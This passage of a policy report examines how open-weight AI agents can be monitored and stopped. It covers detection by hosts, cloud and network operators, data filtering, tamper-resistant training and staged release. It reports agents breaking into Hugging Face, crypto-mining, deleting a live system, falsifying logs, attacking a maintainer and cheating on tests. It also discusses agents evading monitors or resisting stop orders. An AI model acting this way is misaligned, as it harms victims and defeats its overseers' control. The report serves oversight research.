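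Even this unusually rich record has gaps. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of what the record showed, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records. They give deployers a good reason to compare the log with an independent source, as the ROME engineers did with their firewall.

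The investigation also provides a rough rate, which almost no other incident does. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200, or between 1% and 6%, took part in the unauthorised exchange. This rate applies only to these tests, which combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and reduced safeguards. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and scaffold it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. With an open-weight model, the deployer supplies both the instructions and the scaffold, so a test result from one scaffold may be a very poor guide to how the same weights behave in another.

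#### If the model had been open-weight

If the same agents had run on downloaded weights on rented servers, Hugging Face would have discovered the intrusion just as quickly, closed the security holes and changed its passwords, because none of that depended on OpenAI. But it might never have learned who was responsible. The two companies made the connection by comparing stolen credentials, a server name and an account that appeared in both investigations. An honest deployer with good logs could have done the same if it looked and was willing to come forward. A criminal would have stayed silent, and the model's developer would have had no records to search.

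However, open weights were useful to the victim, Hugging Face. It first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. This is one of the few documented cases of open-weight agents doing serious work under pressure. The account comes from the company that ran the agents, which has a business distributing open models, and it does not say how many mistakes they made. But the obstacle it describes is real and would affect any company that relied entirely on closed models for such an investigation.

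Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders had tampered with the public models on its site. If they had, people could have downloaded altered weights without knowing it.

### Nobody collects the logs

Much of what is known about agents in use comes from companies that host closed models. Anthropic, for example, has studied millions of interactions. There is no comparable collection of data for open-weight agents. SentinelLABS points out that people build open weights into systems that "the releasing lab will never observe".

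As a result, nobody knows how many open-weight agents are running, how many have a monitor, or how often they cause serious harm. Even a developer deciding whether to publish its next model has to rely on tests and on incidents that someone happened to report.

The small number of reported incidents is weak evidence that open-weight agents are safe. An incident becomes public only if the deployer keeps a log, works out from it what went wrong, and decides to tell others. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of deployers keep a usable log, half of those recognise a serious incident, and 5% of those publish it. Ten published cases would then represent more than 1,300 real ones. If 20% published, the same ten cases would represent about 330. Nobody has measured any of these percentages, so the true total is very hard to estimate from the number of known cases.

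Comparing published incidents would also make closed models look worse than they are. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages in the company's records, and OpenAI published an account and gave outsiders access. If an open-weight agent did the same damage, the public might learn only of an unexplained break-in at the company it attacked. The lack of data does not show that open-weight agents are more dangerous either. Most may be doing routine, useful work on private servers, where scans will not find them.

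Counting runs would help as much as reporting incidents. The ROME teams described what their agent did wrong but not how many episodes it ran, so a reader cannot tell whether it misbehaved in one episode out of a hundred or one out of a hundred thousand. The insurer can work out such a rate for its own coding agent because it knows how many jobs the agent has done and how many changes its programmers rejected. But it now has no one to send these numbers to and no figures from other companies to compare them with.

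## Who can detect or stop an agent when its deployer does not?

When an employee starts an agent on a rented server and then leaves the firm, nobody reads the agent's log. But the agent still depends on other companies: one rents out the server, another carries its traffic, a bank processes its payments, and others run the email and code accounts it uses. If the model weights are not on the agent's own machine, a hosting company also handles each request to the model. Any of these companies could interrupt the agent, but each sees only part of what it does.

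| Party | Can see | Can cut off | Cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model library | Uploads, downloads and account names | The files and the uploader's account | What people do with the copies they have |
| Host that serves the model | Each request and reply | The customer's access | What the customer does with the replies, or asks other hosts |
| Cloud company | The customer, the processors in use, the volume of traffic | The whole machine | Usually, which model is running and who gave it its task |
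| Network operator | Addresses, times and amounts of data | A connection or an address | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Payment service | Payer, payee and amount | Further payments | What the agent does with what it buys |
| Account service, such as email | Activity in that account | The account and its passwords | Whether a person or an agent is using it |

### Libraries and hosts

Removing a model from a library leaves existing copies working, so the library can only influence which models future agents run on. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study for Arcadia Impact on detecting runaway agents from outside, cites a survey of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories of models with altered safety training. People had downloaded these models 43.1 million times. The altered models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. A library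 could use such figures to decide which altered models to remove first, but download counts don't show how many copies are running, or where.

A host is much better placed because it receives every step of the agent's job as a request, usually along with the text of earlier steps. It can run the same kind of monitor as the insurer, refuse the next step and close the account.

It is less certain that hosts monitor what runs on their systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops that CAISI held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts. It catalogues problems and sets no rules. One participant pointed out that people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material, and added that "a lot of orgs are not monitoring for that". The report also lists the downstream effects of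 open-weight models as hard to track.

Some hosts may have few records to inspect. Bollinger and colleagues note that some providers let business customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs entirely. Companies that host open-weight models probably face demand for the same option.

### Machines, networks and money

A cloud company can stop an agent without knowing anything about the model. In the ROME case, the cloud company's firewall caught the agent's cryptocurrency mining because mining traffic has a recognisable pattern. Many harmful actions have no such pattern. For example, when an agent deletes a folder on its own server, deleting the wrong one looks much like deleting the right one. A security engineer who had spent years trying to flag unusual behaviour automatically told Bollinger and colleagues that "we never really succeeded at that", and that rules people wrote for known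 threats had worked better.

Switching off a machine also stops everything else on it, so a cloud company will usually want to contact the customer first. If the customer's contact person is the employee who left, nobody will answer. The cloud company then needs a rule for what to do after a few days without a reply.

Network operators can see where a machine sends encrypted traffic but not what the traffic contains. An operator may therefore notice that a server contacts a model host's address every few seconds all night. An agent that runs on local weights does not produce this pattern. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues in an interview that such an agent's traces would be indistinguishable from those of a person using the same computer, browser and connection.

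Money is a more dependable limit on an agent that nobody is looking after. By the study's estimate, a very active agent that buys its model's output from a commercial provider could use 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) a day, at a cost of about $75 a day, or more than $27,000 a year. An abandoned agent on a rented server will stop when the payment card expires, if not sooner. But Bollinger and colleagues warn that a runaway agent might avoid paying by breaking into other people's machines. An agent on its owner's hardware runs up no bill except for electricity.

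Account services can act against an agent without finding the machine it runs on. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they worked from many short-lived sandboxes and kept moving their coordinating servers between public services, so several companies may each have hosted part of the attack without seeing all of it. Hugging Face could not switch off the agents, but it could revoke the credentials they had stolen and rebuild the machines they had entered. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the agents relied mainly on stolen credentials once they were inside, and recommends narrow permissions and credentials that expire quickly. These measures work against both open and closed models.

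### Is traffic to model providers the best place to look?

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies moved quickly to contain their agents after the incidents of summer 2026, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace. In the Arcadia study, researchers tried to close that gap from outside. They interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and human rights investigation, and listed 12 traces a runaway agent might leave. They also distinguished four kinds of deployment, which differ in what an outsider can see.

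| Deployment | Where the model runs | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted, for an organisation's own use | In the cloud or with a model provider | Dashboards or log files left open by mistake |
| Built into a vendor's product | With the vendor or its provider | The vendor's security record and published lists of components |
| Hybrid, with tools on a local machine | With a model provider | Connections to the provider's addresses |
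| Fully local | On the operator's own machine | Leaked data, or faults in code the agent has published |

The study's boldest claim is that the connections in the third row are the most reliable place to detect a runaway agent. It argues that only a few companies have enough hardware to run the most capable models, so an agent that depends on such a model must contact one of those companies for every step of its reasoning, however well it hides otherwise.

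The evidence for this is thin. The phrase "single most reliable" comes from one interviewee, a cybersecurity director, and the chapter on infrastructure draws on only four interviews. The study's table rates monitoring this traffic as medium in feasibility, and reports from users as high in both feasibility and value. The study also acknowledges that so many legitimate programs now contact model providers that the amount of traffic is a weak signal, and only unusual scale or timing would stand out.

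Open-weight models are a more basic problem for the claim. An agent that runs on local weights sends no requests to a provider, and the study describes the external traces of a fully local agent as "close to zero". The study mostly sets this case aside because several interviewees thought that models on consumer hardware reason too poorly to be a near-term threat. One called models that run on machines costing less than $5,000 "really not that smart".

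Guan and colleagues designed their worm to use models on captured machines instead of a provider's models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider that demonstration even more concerning than the escape of OpenAI's agents. Monitoring traffic to well-known providers' addresses would have missed the worm, but someone monitoring the captured network could have noticed machines sending each other requests.

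The study also predicts that the traffic will become more revealing as models gain more of their ability from long reasoning during use. But small models can also reason for longer, as the smaller gpt-oss model does on its high setting.

The claim is stronger for an agent that needs the best closed models, which far outperformed open-weight ones in Palisade's copying tests. But the provider of a closed model already receives every request in readable form. An outside observer sees only encrypted connections, so traffic monitoring helps mainly when the provider isn't checking those requests.

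It is also little help against an agent that stays where it was deployed. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish agents that escape and gather resources from agents that do harm with access their deployer gave them. They consider the second kind more urgent because it requires no new capability. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was meant to repair a routine fault. It decided to delete and rebuild a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Customers could see the outage, but nothing visible outside the company indicated that an agent had caused it.

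### How hardware keeps the largest models in view

Memory largely determines how many agents can avoid outside providers. The size of a model's weights in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes the model smaller but usually slightly less accurate. The table applies this formula to graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory.

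| Parameters | Size at 4 bits | Size at 8 bits | Processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion (such as Qwen3.6-27B) | 13.5 GB | 27 GB | 1 |
| 117 billion (such as gpt-oss-120b) | 58.5 GB | 117 GB | 1 at 4 bits, 2 at 8 bits |
| 1 trillion (about the size of Kimi K2) | 500 GB | 1,000 GB | 7 at 4 bits, 13 at 8 bits |

These figures cover only the weights, but a working agent needs some extra memory for the text it is processing. The cybersecurity director in the Arcadia study gave higher figures of 8 to 16 processors for a frontier model and 72 or more for a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the weights for each word. Those numbers probably describe a service with many simultaneous users. The larger gpt-oss model is also a mixture of experts, but it fits on one processor.

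A trillion-parameter model therefore needs something like an eight-processor server. Most people who want one will rent it, so a cloud company will have their name and payment record and be able to switch the machine off. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each processor, the server would cost $384 a day. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

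A data centre's owner can reach the servers an agent runs on but has little control over the agent, because many legitimate customers rent the same servers and the cloud company ordinarily doesn't know what they compute. A firm can also buy a server and put it in its own building. One interviewee suggested tracking large data centres by satellite and through announcements of chip purchases, but neither method would reveal an individual server.

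At 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so it can run where no cloud company can detect or stop it. Small models are not harmless, since this one matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's copying tests.

The dividing line will also move. An interviewee in the Arcadia study expected it to shift in favour of the cloud, because memory prices had roughly tripled between 2024 and early 2026. Better small models and tighter compression favour local hardware instead. In a comment under Hugging Face's incident report, one reader says that GLM-5.2, the large model the company used in its investigation, runs on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop computers. If so, what was probably the most capable open-weight model in June can already run on desktop machines. After a large model's release, oversight of data centres can help only until a smaller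 model has similar abilities.

### What users report

When an agent leaves no trace in anyone's infrastructure, the people it affects may still notice. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collects such observations from the social network X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a search that found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with signs of a problem and included a screenshot or a shared conversation. A cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420. A stronger model then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for evidence that an AI system had acted against its user's intentions or concealed something. After the researchers removed duplicates, 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 had scored at least 5.

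The scoring was reasonably careful. On 52 test posts, the model's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents received the lowest passing score, which allows for partial evidence or minor behaviour, and none scored 9.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. More talk about the subject therefore does not explain the whole increase, although more people using agents might. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July, nearly double the number in June. That is close to the figure for the month to 12 March, so the monthly count seems to fluctuate. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and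 ignoring instructions* (2026) puts the total for 2026 at more than 1,600 by late August.

In the most serious case, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used code library. A volunteer who maintains the library rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. He wrote about the incident, and the agent's owner later came forward with its instructions, which had not called for anything like this. The maintainer detected behavior that the deployer had missed, and he did not need to know which model the agent used.

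Most of the reports probably come from users who caught their own agent misbehaving, so the method over-represents deployers who pay at least some attention. It tends to miss abandoned agents, which have no user to post a screenshot, and agents run by criminals, who will not post one. The totals cover all kinds of AI systems and do not include a separate rate for open-weight agents.

Even a good incident report does not stop an agent by itself. Bollinger and colleagues consider these reports particularly valuable for local agents, which no company monitors, but they found no mechanism that commits a government or company to investigate. Rao and colleagues record confusion among practitioners about where to report a model's behaviour. Matias and Zhang want independent reporting that includes open models and agents. For such reporting to help with an agent that is still running, whoever receives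 a report needs a way to find the company that can cut the agent off.

### Checking customers and identifying agents

One proposal would have cloud companies verify who rents powerful machines, much as banks verify who opens an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to establish the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule. Without such a rule, each cloud company can decide how closely to check, and a working payment card may be enough.

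The reporting duty would have done little about agents on downloaded weights, because it covered training and these agents run on a model someone else has already trained. The identity check is more relevant because it would give the cloud company a real person to call after a complaint, though it would not detect a runaway agent. Criminals can use stolen identities or rent servers abroad, so the check works best for careless deployers and abandoned agents.

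Agent identifiers would extend the idea from machines to actions. The insurer would register its agent and receive a digital credential tied to the company. The agent would present this credential whenever it logged in to another firm's system. That firm could then check the credential, limit what the agent may do and report any misbehaviour to the insurer. Rao and colleagues mention one design that builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets one app act in a user's account on another. They say agent identifiers are not yet standardised or mature.

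Identifiers make only cooperative agents traceable, because an uncooperative agent can leave its identifier out and use an ordinary browser to pass for a person. A website can prevent this only by asking every visitor to prove that they are either a registered agent or a human, which affects far more people than those who run agents.

### Privacy

Many deployers choose open weights so that no outside company reads their data. If hosts and cloud companies had to inspect everything their customers run, everyone who rents a machine would lose that privacy, and the inspections still wouldn't affect criminals who use their own hardware.

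Inspection would also mostly expose innocent customers. Suppose a host serves 100,000 agents, of which ten are out of control, and its detector catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff would have to inspect the work of about 1,009 customers to find nine dangerous agents. Even a single look at some of the data, such as medical records or legal files, could do harm.

Rao and colleagues list privacy risk among the barriers to monitoring, and point out that some logs contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. They also cite a warning that even if an agent's identifier contains no name, a third party may be able to work out who its user is from the times and details of the agent's actions.

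The objection is strong against routine inspection of content but much weaker against keeping a record of who rented which machine and when. A cloud company needs most of that record for billing anyway. If the abandoned agent starts sending fraudulent emails, a recipient can report the sending address. The company can then look up the customer, try to reach someone at the firm, and pause the machine if nobody answers, all without reading other customers' files. But this process starts only after someone has been harmed and has complained.

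Bollinger and colleagues suggest a voluntary pool in which people who run local agents would share security logs and receive an analysis of anything unusual in return. The insurer could also send its figures to this pool. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that malicious operators would not join, and one of their interviewees thought voluntary sharing "deeply unlikely" even among legitimate organisations. Members would have less to fear from sharing only counts of incidents and runs than from sharing their logs.

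## What has to be done before release because it cannot be done afterwards?

A cloud company can switch off a machine and a library can take down a file, but neither can change a copy of the weights that someone has already downloaded. Before release, the developer therefore has to build in any property it wants every copy to have and finish any test whose result could stop the release.

The weights determine what a model knows, how it tends to behave and how easily further training changes either, so these properties come with every copy, whereas a deployer can skip a supplied filter. Before release, a developer can also embed a fingerprint, a hidden pattern that helps researchers work out which model a derivative came from. Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat such marks with some effort. Even if the fingerprint is intact, somebody has to find the derivative before it can be identified.

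### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a developer can keep a model permanently ignorant of a dangerous subject by removing it from the training data. The subject they chose was biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They then tested the models' knowledge with exam questions, written by experts, that were related to the danger but harmless in themselves.

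Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and readmit the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. In a milder version, they used the classifier in the final phase, and it readmitted nearly half of the flagged documents, so the word list alone discards a lot of ordinary science. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

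The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the biology questions. They did no better than guessing on a harder version of those questions, in which a model cannot compare the possible answers.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on 305 million tokens of text about the subject. This took about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. The models largely withstood this training, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One other kind of tampering raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not their scores on the harder exam.

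Ten thousand training steps is a record for this kind of test, but the training took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 an hour for each. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think the main bottleneck is good training material, since the exam and documents they used had cost another group more than $200,000 to produce. That expense protects against a lone amateur, but it protects less well once someone with more money has done the work, because that person can publish the altered model for everyone else.

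#### Supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if somebody provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of 1,000 biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the summary with the answer.

They compared filtering with circuit breaking, training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The two methods fail under different conditions.

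| Challenge | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Long further training on the dangerous subject | Largely holds | Fails much sooner |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Further training, then answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

A developer can use both methods on one model. O'Brien and colleagues found that the combination resisted more kinds of attack than either method alone, but it still failed the last test in the table. The first row also matters to honest deployers. If the insurer fine-tuned such a model on its own code, the model would still lack the biology knowledge, but it would probably lose the protection against supplied answers without anyone noticing.

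This weakness is most serious for agents, because an agent with a search tool can look up information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so filtering may still give useful protection where the information is hard to find.

#### How much filtering is enough

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Even so, gpt-oss performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

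The most likely explanation is that a model can still learn most of a subject from half the material on it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed almost everything that mentioned it. The models also differed greatly in size and ability, so nobody can be sure. Casper and colleagues conclude that the method depends on how developers carry it out, and complain that model cards rarely state how much data was removed. A buyer who reads "we filtered the training data" therefore learns very little. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also small, text-only and weaker than other models of their size, so it is unclear how well strict filtering would work on a leading model that can work out some of the missing facts by reasoning.

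### Training a model to resist changes

Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a safeguard that is already in the model. The best-known method is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to remove the safeguard, then adjusts the weights so that the attack works less well. After many rounds, fine-tuning should no longer remove the safeguard easily.

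TAR's first results looked promising, but O'Brien and colleagues cite two later groups who found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. It also made the models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison for these reasons, and because it is expensive and delicate to run.

Part of the problem was how researchers had tested such defences. Developers have to choose which attacks to simulate, and real attackers can use others. If the test attacks are similar to those used in training, the defence will look stronger than it is. Tse and colleagues warn that evaluations can mislead reviewers in this way, and that reports of a model's resistance should include wide margins of uncertainty.

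Most training after the main phase changes how readily a model uses what it knows but leaves the knowledge in place, so a little more training can bring it back. This also applies to "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to delete a subject from a finished model. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than delete it, and that very little further training, even on unrelated material, has been enough to recover it.

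Casper and colleagues think such methods can at most make harmful changes laborious. That would still help, since a criminal who needs a month and a specialist may choose another model. At present, though, a developer that publishes weights should assume somebody will remove the safeguard.

### Does any of this help against loss of control?

Most of this research concerns people who misuse a model. A developer worried about loss of control would want to remove other things, such as the model's ability to copy itself to another machine or get around a monitor. These abilities don't come from a small set of documents. The agents that copied themselves in Palisade's experiments had to plan, write code, correct their mistakes and keep working towards a goal. The insurer wants its coding agent to do the same, so a developer that removed those skills would have nothing useful to release.

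A developer could leave descriptions of monitors and off switches out of the training data, but the open-book results suggest that a model wouldn't stay ignorant of them for long. An agent can learn about its own monitor while it works, from its instructions, the files it can open or a web search.

Hacking skill is a harder case, because an agent needs it to break into other machines but can do plenty of useful work without it. Thinking Machines suspects that some dangerous abilities appear only if a developer trains for them, but regards this as an open research question. Z.AI's recent models provide some evidence. According to *GLM-5.3*, the company's model card on Hugging Face, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from later training. Its score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, and from 46.2 to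 66.9 on DeepSWE, a test of ordinary software work.

Filtering the base model's data could not have prevented that jump alone, because the base model did not change. Z.AI calls the skill "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks. Leaving out the practice would presumably have made the model worse at hacking, although nobody outside Z.AI can say by how much. But someone with enough funding to adapt the model could still have added the practice later.

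A developer might also want to build in a willingness to accept oversight, so that an agent stops when told to and doesn't hide its mistakes. Filtering training data has a poor record with tendencies like this. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data without toxic and other harmful text, and found that filtering had not made them consistently harder to corrupt by further training. They suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which a model can get only from a few documents, and not on behaviour that requires no special knowledge. If so, filtering is unlikely to protect an agent's willingness to stop when told to, because ignoring an order requires no special knowledge.

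A deployer can also weaken this tendency by accident. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its agent on 5,000 successful repairs, all completed without a programmer stopping the agent partway. The agent might become better at repairs and less likely to stop when told to. *Deep Ignorance* offers no evidence either way, since its models weren't trained to act as agents. The insurer would have to test this itself by interrupting the agent in a sandbox before and after the fine-tuning.

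A developer can leave biology out of a model's training data, but currently has no equivalent measure for loss of control. It should still train the model to accept oversight, because many deployers will never alter the model, but it cannot count on every copy keeping that training.

### Testing the model in its worst altered form

If anyone can alter a model after release, a test of the unaltered version covers only part of the risk. Before release, the developer can make harmful alterations in private and test the altered model.

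OpenAI did this with the larger gpt-oss model before its release in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained versions to be as good as possible at dangerous biology or at hacking.

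The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it learned to use a web browser well. It still scored below o3, a closed model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit, found it about equal to o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

The hacking version hardly improved after training on 264 practice challenges. Its gain on professional-level challenges was small enough to be due to chance. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every version scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to the model's general weaknesses as an agent. It managed its time badly, used its tools poorly and gave up on good ideas too early.

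That explanation matters for loss of control because the same weaknesses would hamper an agent that tried to escape supervision. Every developer of coding agents is also trying to fix them. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, released less than a year after gpt-oss, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 in the institute's own simulated networks. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but a developer today could not assume that its model would fail for lack of persistence.

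Thinking Machines followed a similar plan with the altered versions of Inkling described earlier. Its outside testers included Scale AI, which looked for general misuse; Handshake AI, which looked for harm to vulnerable users; FAR.AI, which looked for help with weapons and cyberattacks; and Apollo Research, which tested for scheming and sabotage. The company also asked whether the way Inkling handles images and sound, or how easily it can be customised, might make existing dangers more accessible. It published its conclusions without scores, but other researchers can repeat the tests because the weights are public.

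Both companies used the results to decide whether to publish, which is the main reason to test before release. Both also compared their altered models with other open-weight models that they had not altered in the same way, or did not report altering. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison understates what the older models could do for a malicious user. It therefore probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was.

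Other limitations could instead make the test underestimate what attackers can do. OpenAI used simple scaffolds, and an attacker might build a better one. A failed attempt to bring out an ability also doesn't prove that nobody else will succeed. The weights will still be available in three years, when tools and training methods have improved, so the test can only estimate the worst that people can do with the model now.

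#### A worst-case test for loss of control

Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines altered its model to make it resist oversight. OpenAI tracks three kinds of severe risk, and Wallace and colleagues studied two of them, biology and hacking. They left out self-improvement, the risk most closely related to loss of control, because they judged that the model was far from dangerous in that respect and that extra training would not change this. Thinking Machines reports testing its altered versions only on weapons and cyberattacks.

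A developer could also train a version of the model to sabotage coding work while appearing helpful, test it behind the kind of monitor a careful deployer would use, and publish how much of the sabotage the monitor caught. The insurer would then have some idea whether its own monitor could catch a model that was trying to do harm.

The developer could also test for accidental damage by fine-tuning the model on twenty ordinary company datasets, such as customer emails and finished code, and checking whether each version still stops when told to and reports its errors. If three versions got noticeably worse, the developer could warn deployers which kinds of data to avoid, or delay the release and repair the model. These tests would cost far less than training the model did, and would be more useful to the insurer than another biology test.

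### Staged release

Testing cannot reveal everything that users will do. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service, perhaps starting with a few vetted partners before opening it to the public, and publishes the weights last. Until then, the developer can read logs, ban accounts, correct the model and cancel the release of the weights.

Thinking Machines suggests hosted fine-tuning, described earlier, as a further stage. This may be the most informative stage for assessing loss-of-control risk, because the developer can see how ordinary customisation changes the model's behaviour while it can still act on what it finds.

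Early access also gives defenders time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview let trusted partners find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Each repair also stops a runaway agent from using that flaw to enter a machine.

#### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios, selected security partners had access in controlled environments while the company tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Z.AI then offered broader access through its own service. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.AI released the weights on the evening of 28 August.

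A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly justify delaying a release of weights on safety grounds. Concordia later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral judge, but the delay still sets a precedent.

According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.AI said it had added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. All of these protections could operate on Z.AI's machines during the two weeks, but after 28 August only the training came with every downloaded copy. The licence did little to replace the others. It requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service to others,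 so it exempts the insurer running the model in its server room and nearly every small host.

Outside assessments were published after the weights were released. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the release and rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues published theirs after 32 days. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in that contrast. After 63 days, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular had found the model violating instructions in some of its tests.

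Better refusals would have made little difference to a skilled attacker, who could remove them. Irregular's finding is different, because an honest deployer needs an agent that follows instructions and doesn't want to remove that behaviour. If Z.AI had learned of the problem before 28 August, it could have tried to correct it for everyone. After that, it could only offer a new version and hope that people would switch. The model card has shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

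#### How long should a stage last?

The number of runs in a two-week trial matters more than its length. Suppose partners run a new agent 1,000 times a day for two weeks and order it to stop during each run, and it always stops. After 14,000 successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 4,700 (the usual 95% limit, which is three divided by the number of runs). If deployers later gave a million such orders a day, the agent could ignore more than 200 of them. The estimate also assumes that the partners use the agent as later deployers will, which is doubtful if the partners are all security experts working in controlled environments.

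A stage is also of limited use if it has to end in release. Z.AI announced the length of its delay at the start and released the weights on schedule. The company may have been ready to cancel, but it did not publicly say what finding would have made it do so. Thinking Machines insists that the stages should not lead automatically to open weights, but it has not set stop conditions either and promises a more detailed framework. A developer could commit in advance to requiring, for example, 100,000 monitored runs, at least two outside reports and a public list of results that would stop the release.

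Developers have reasons to release quickly, since small security teams want the same tools as large ones and a rival may publish a similar model first. But Tse and colleagues argue that developers should choose among several channels, such as access for vetted researchers or downloads for approved users, before deciding on full release. A developer that is unsure can wait and still release the model fully later.

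### Encrypted weights and hardware locks

Some researchers hope to let people download a model without giving up all control over it. The developer would encrypt the weights, and a graphics processor would decrypt them only after receiving an authorised key. If the developer discovered a serious fault, it could refuse to issue new keys, and copies that needed one would stop working.

Tse and colleagues call these methods promising but say nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of a frontier model. A related idea is to train certain abilities into separate modules and leave those modules out of the public version, but researchers have shown this only with small models.

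A single leaked copy of the decrypted weights would run without a key, so even a working lock would have to keep them inside the processor every time, on machines the attacker owns. The lock would also take away part of what the insurer wanted from open weights. If the insurer's coding agent needed a key from the developer each morning, the developer, or a government with power over the developer, could stop the agent as abruptly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5.

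## Who is legally responsible for overseeing an open-weight agent?

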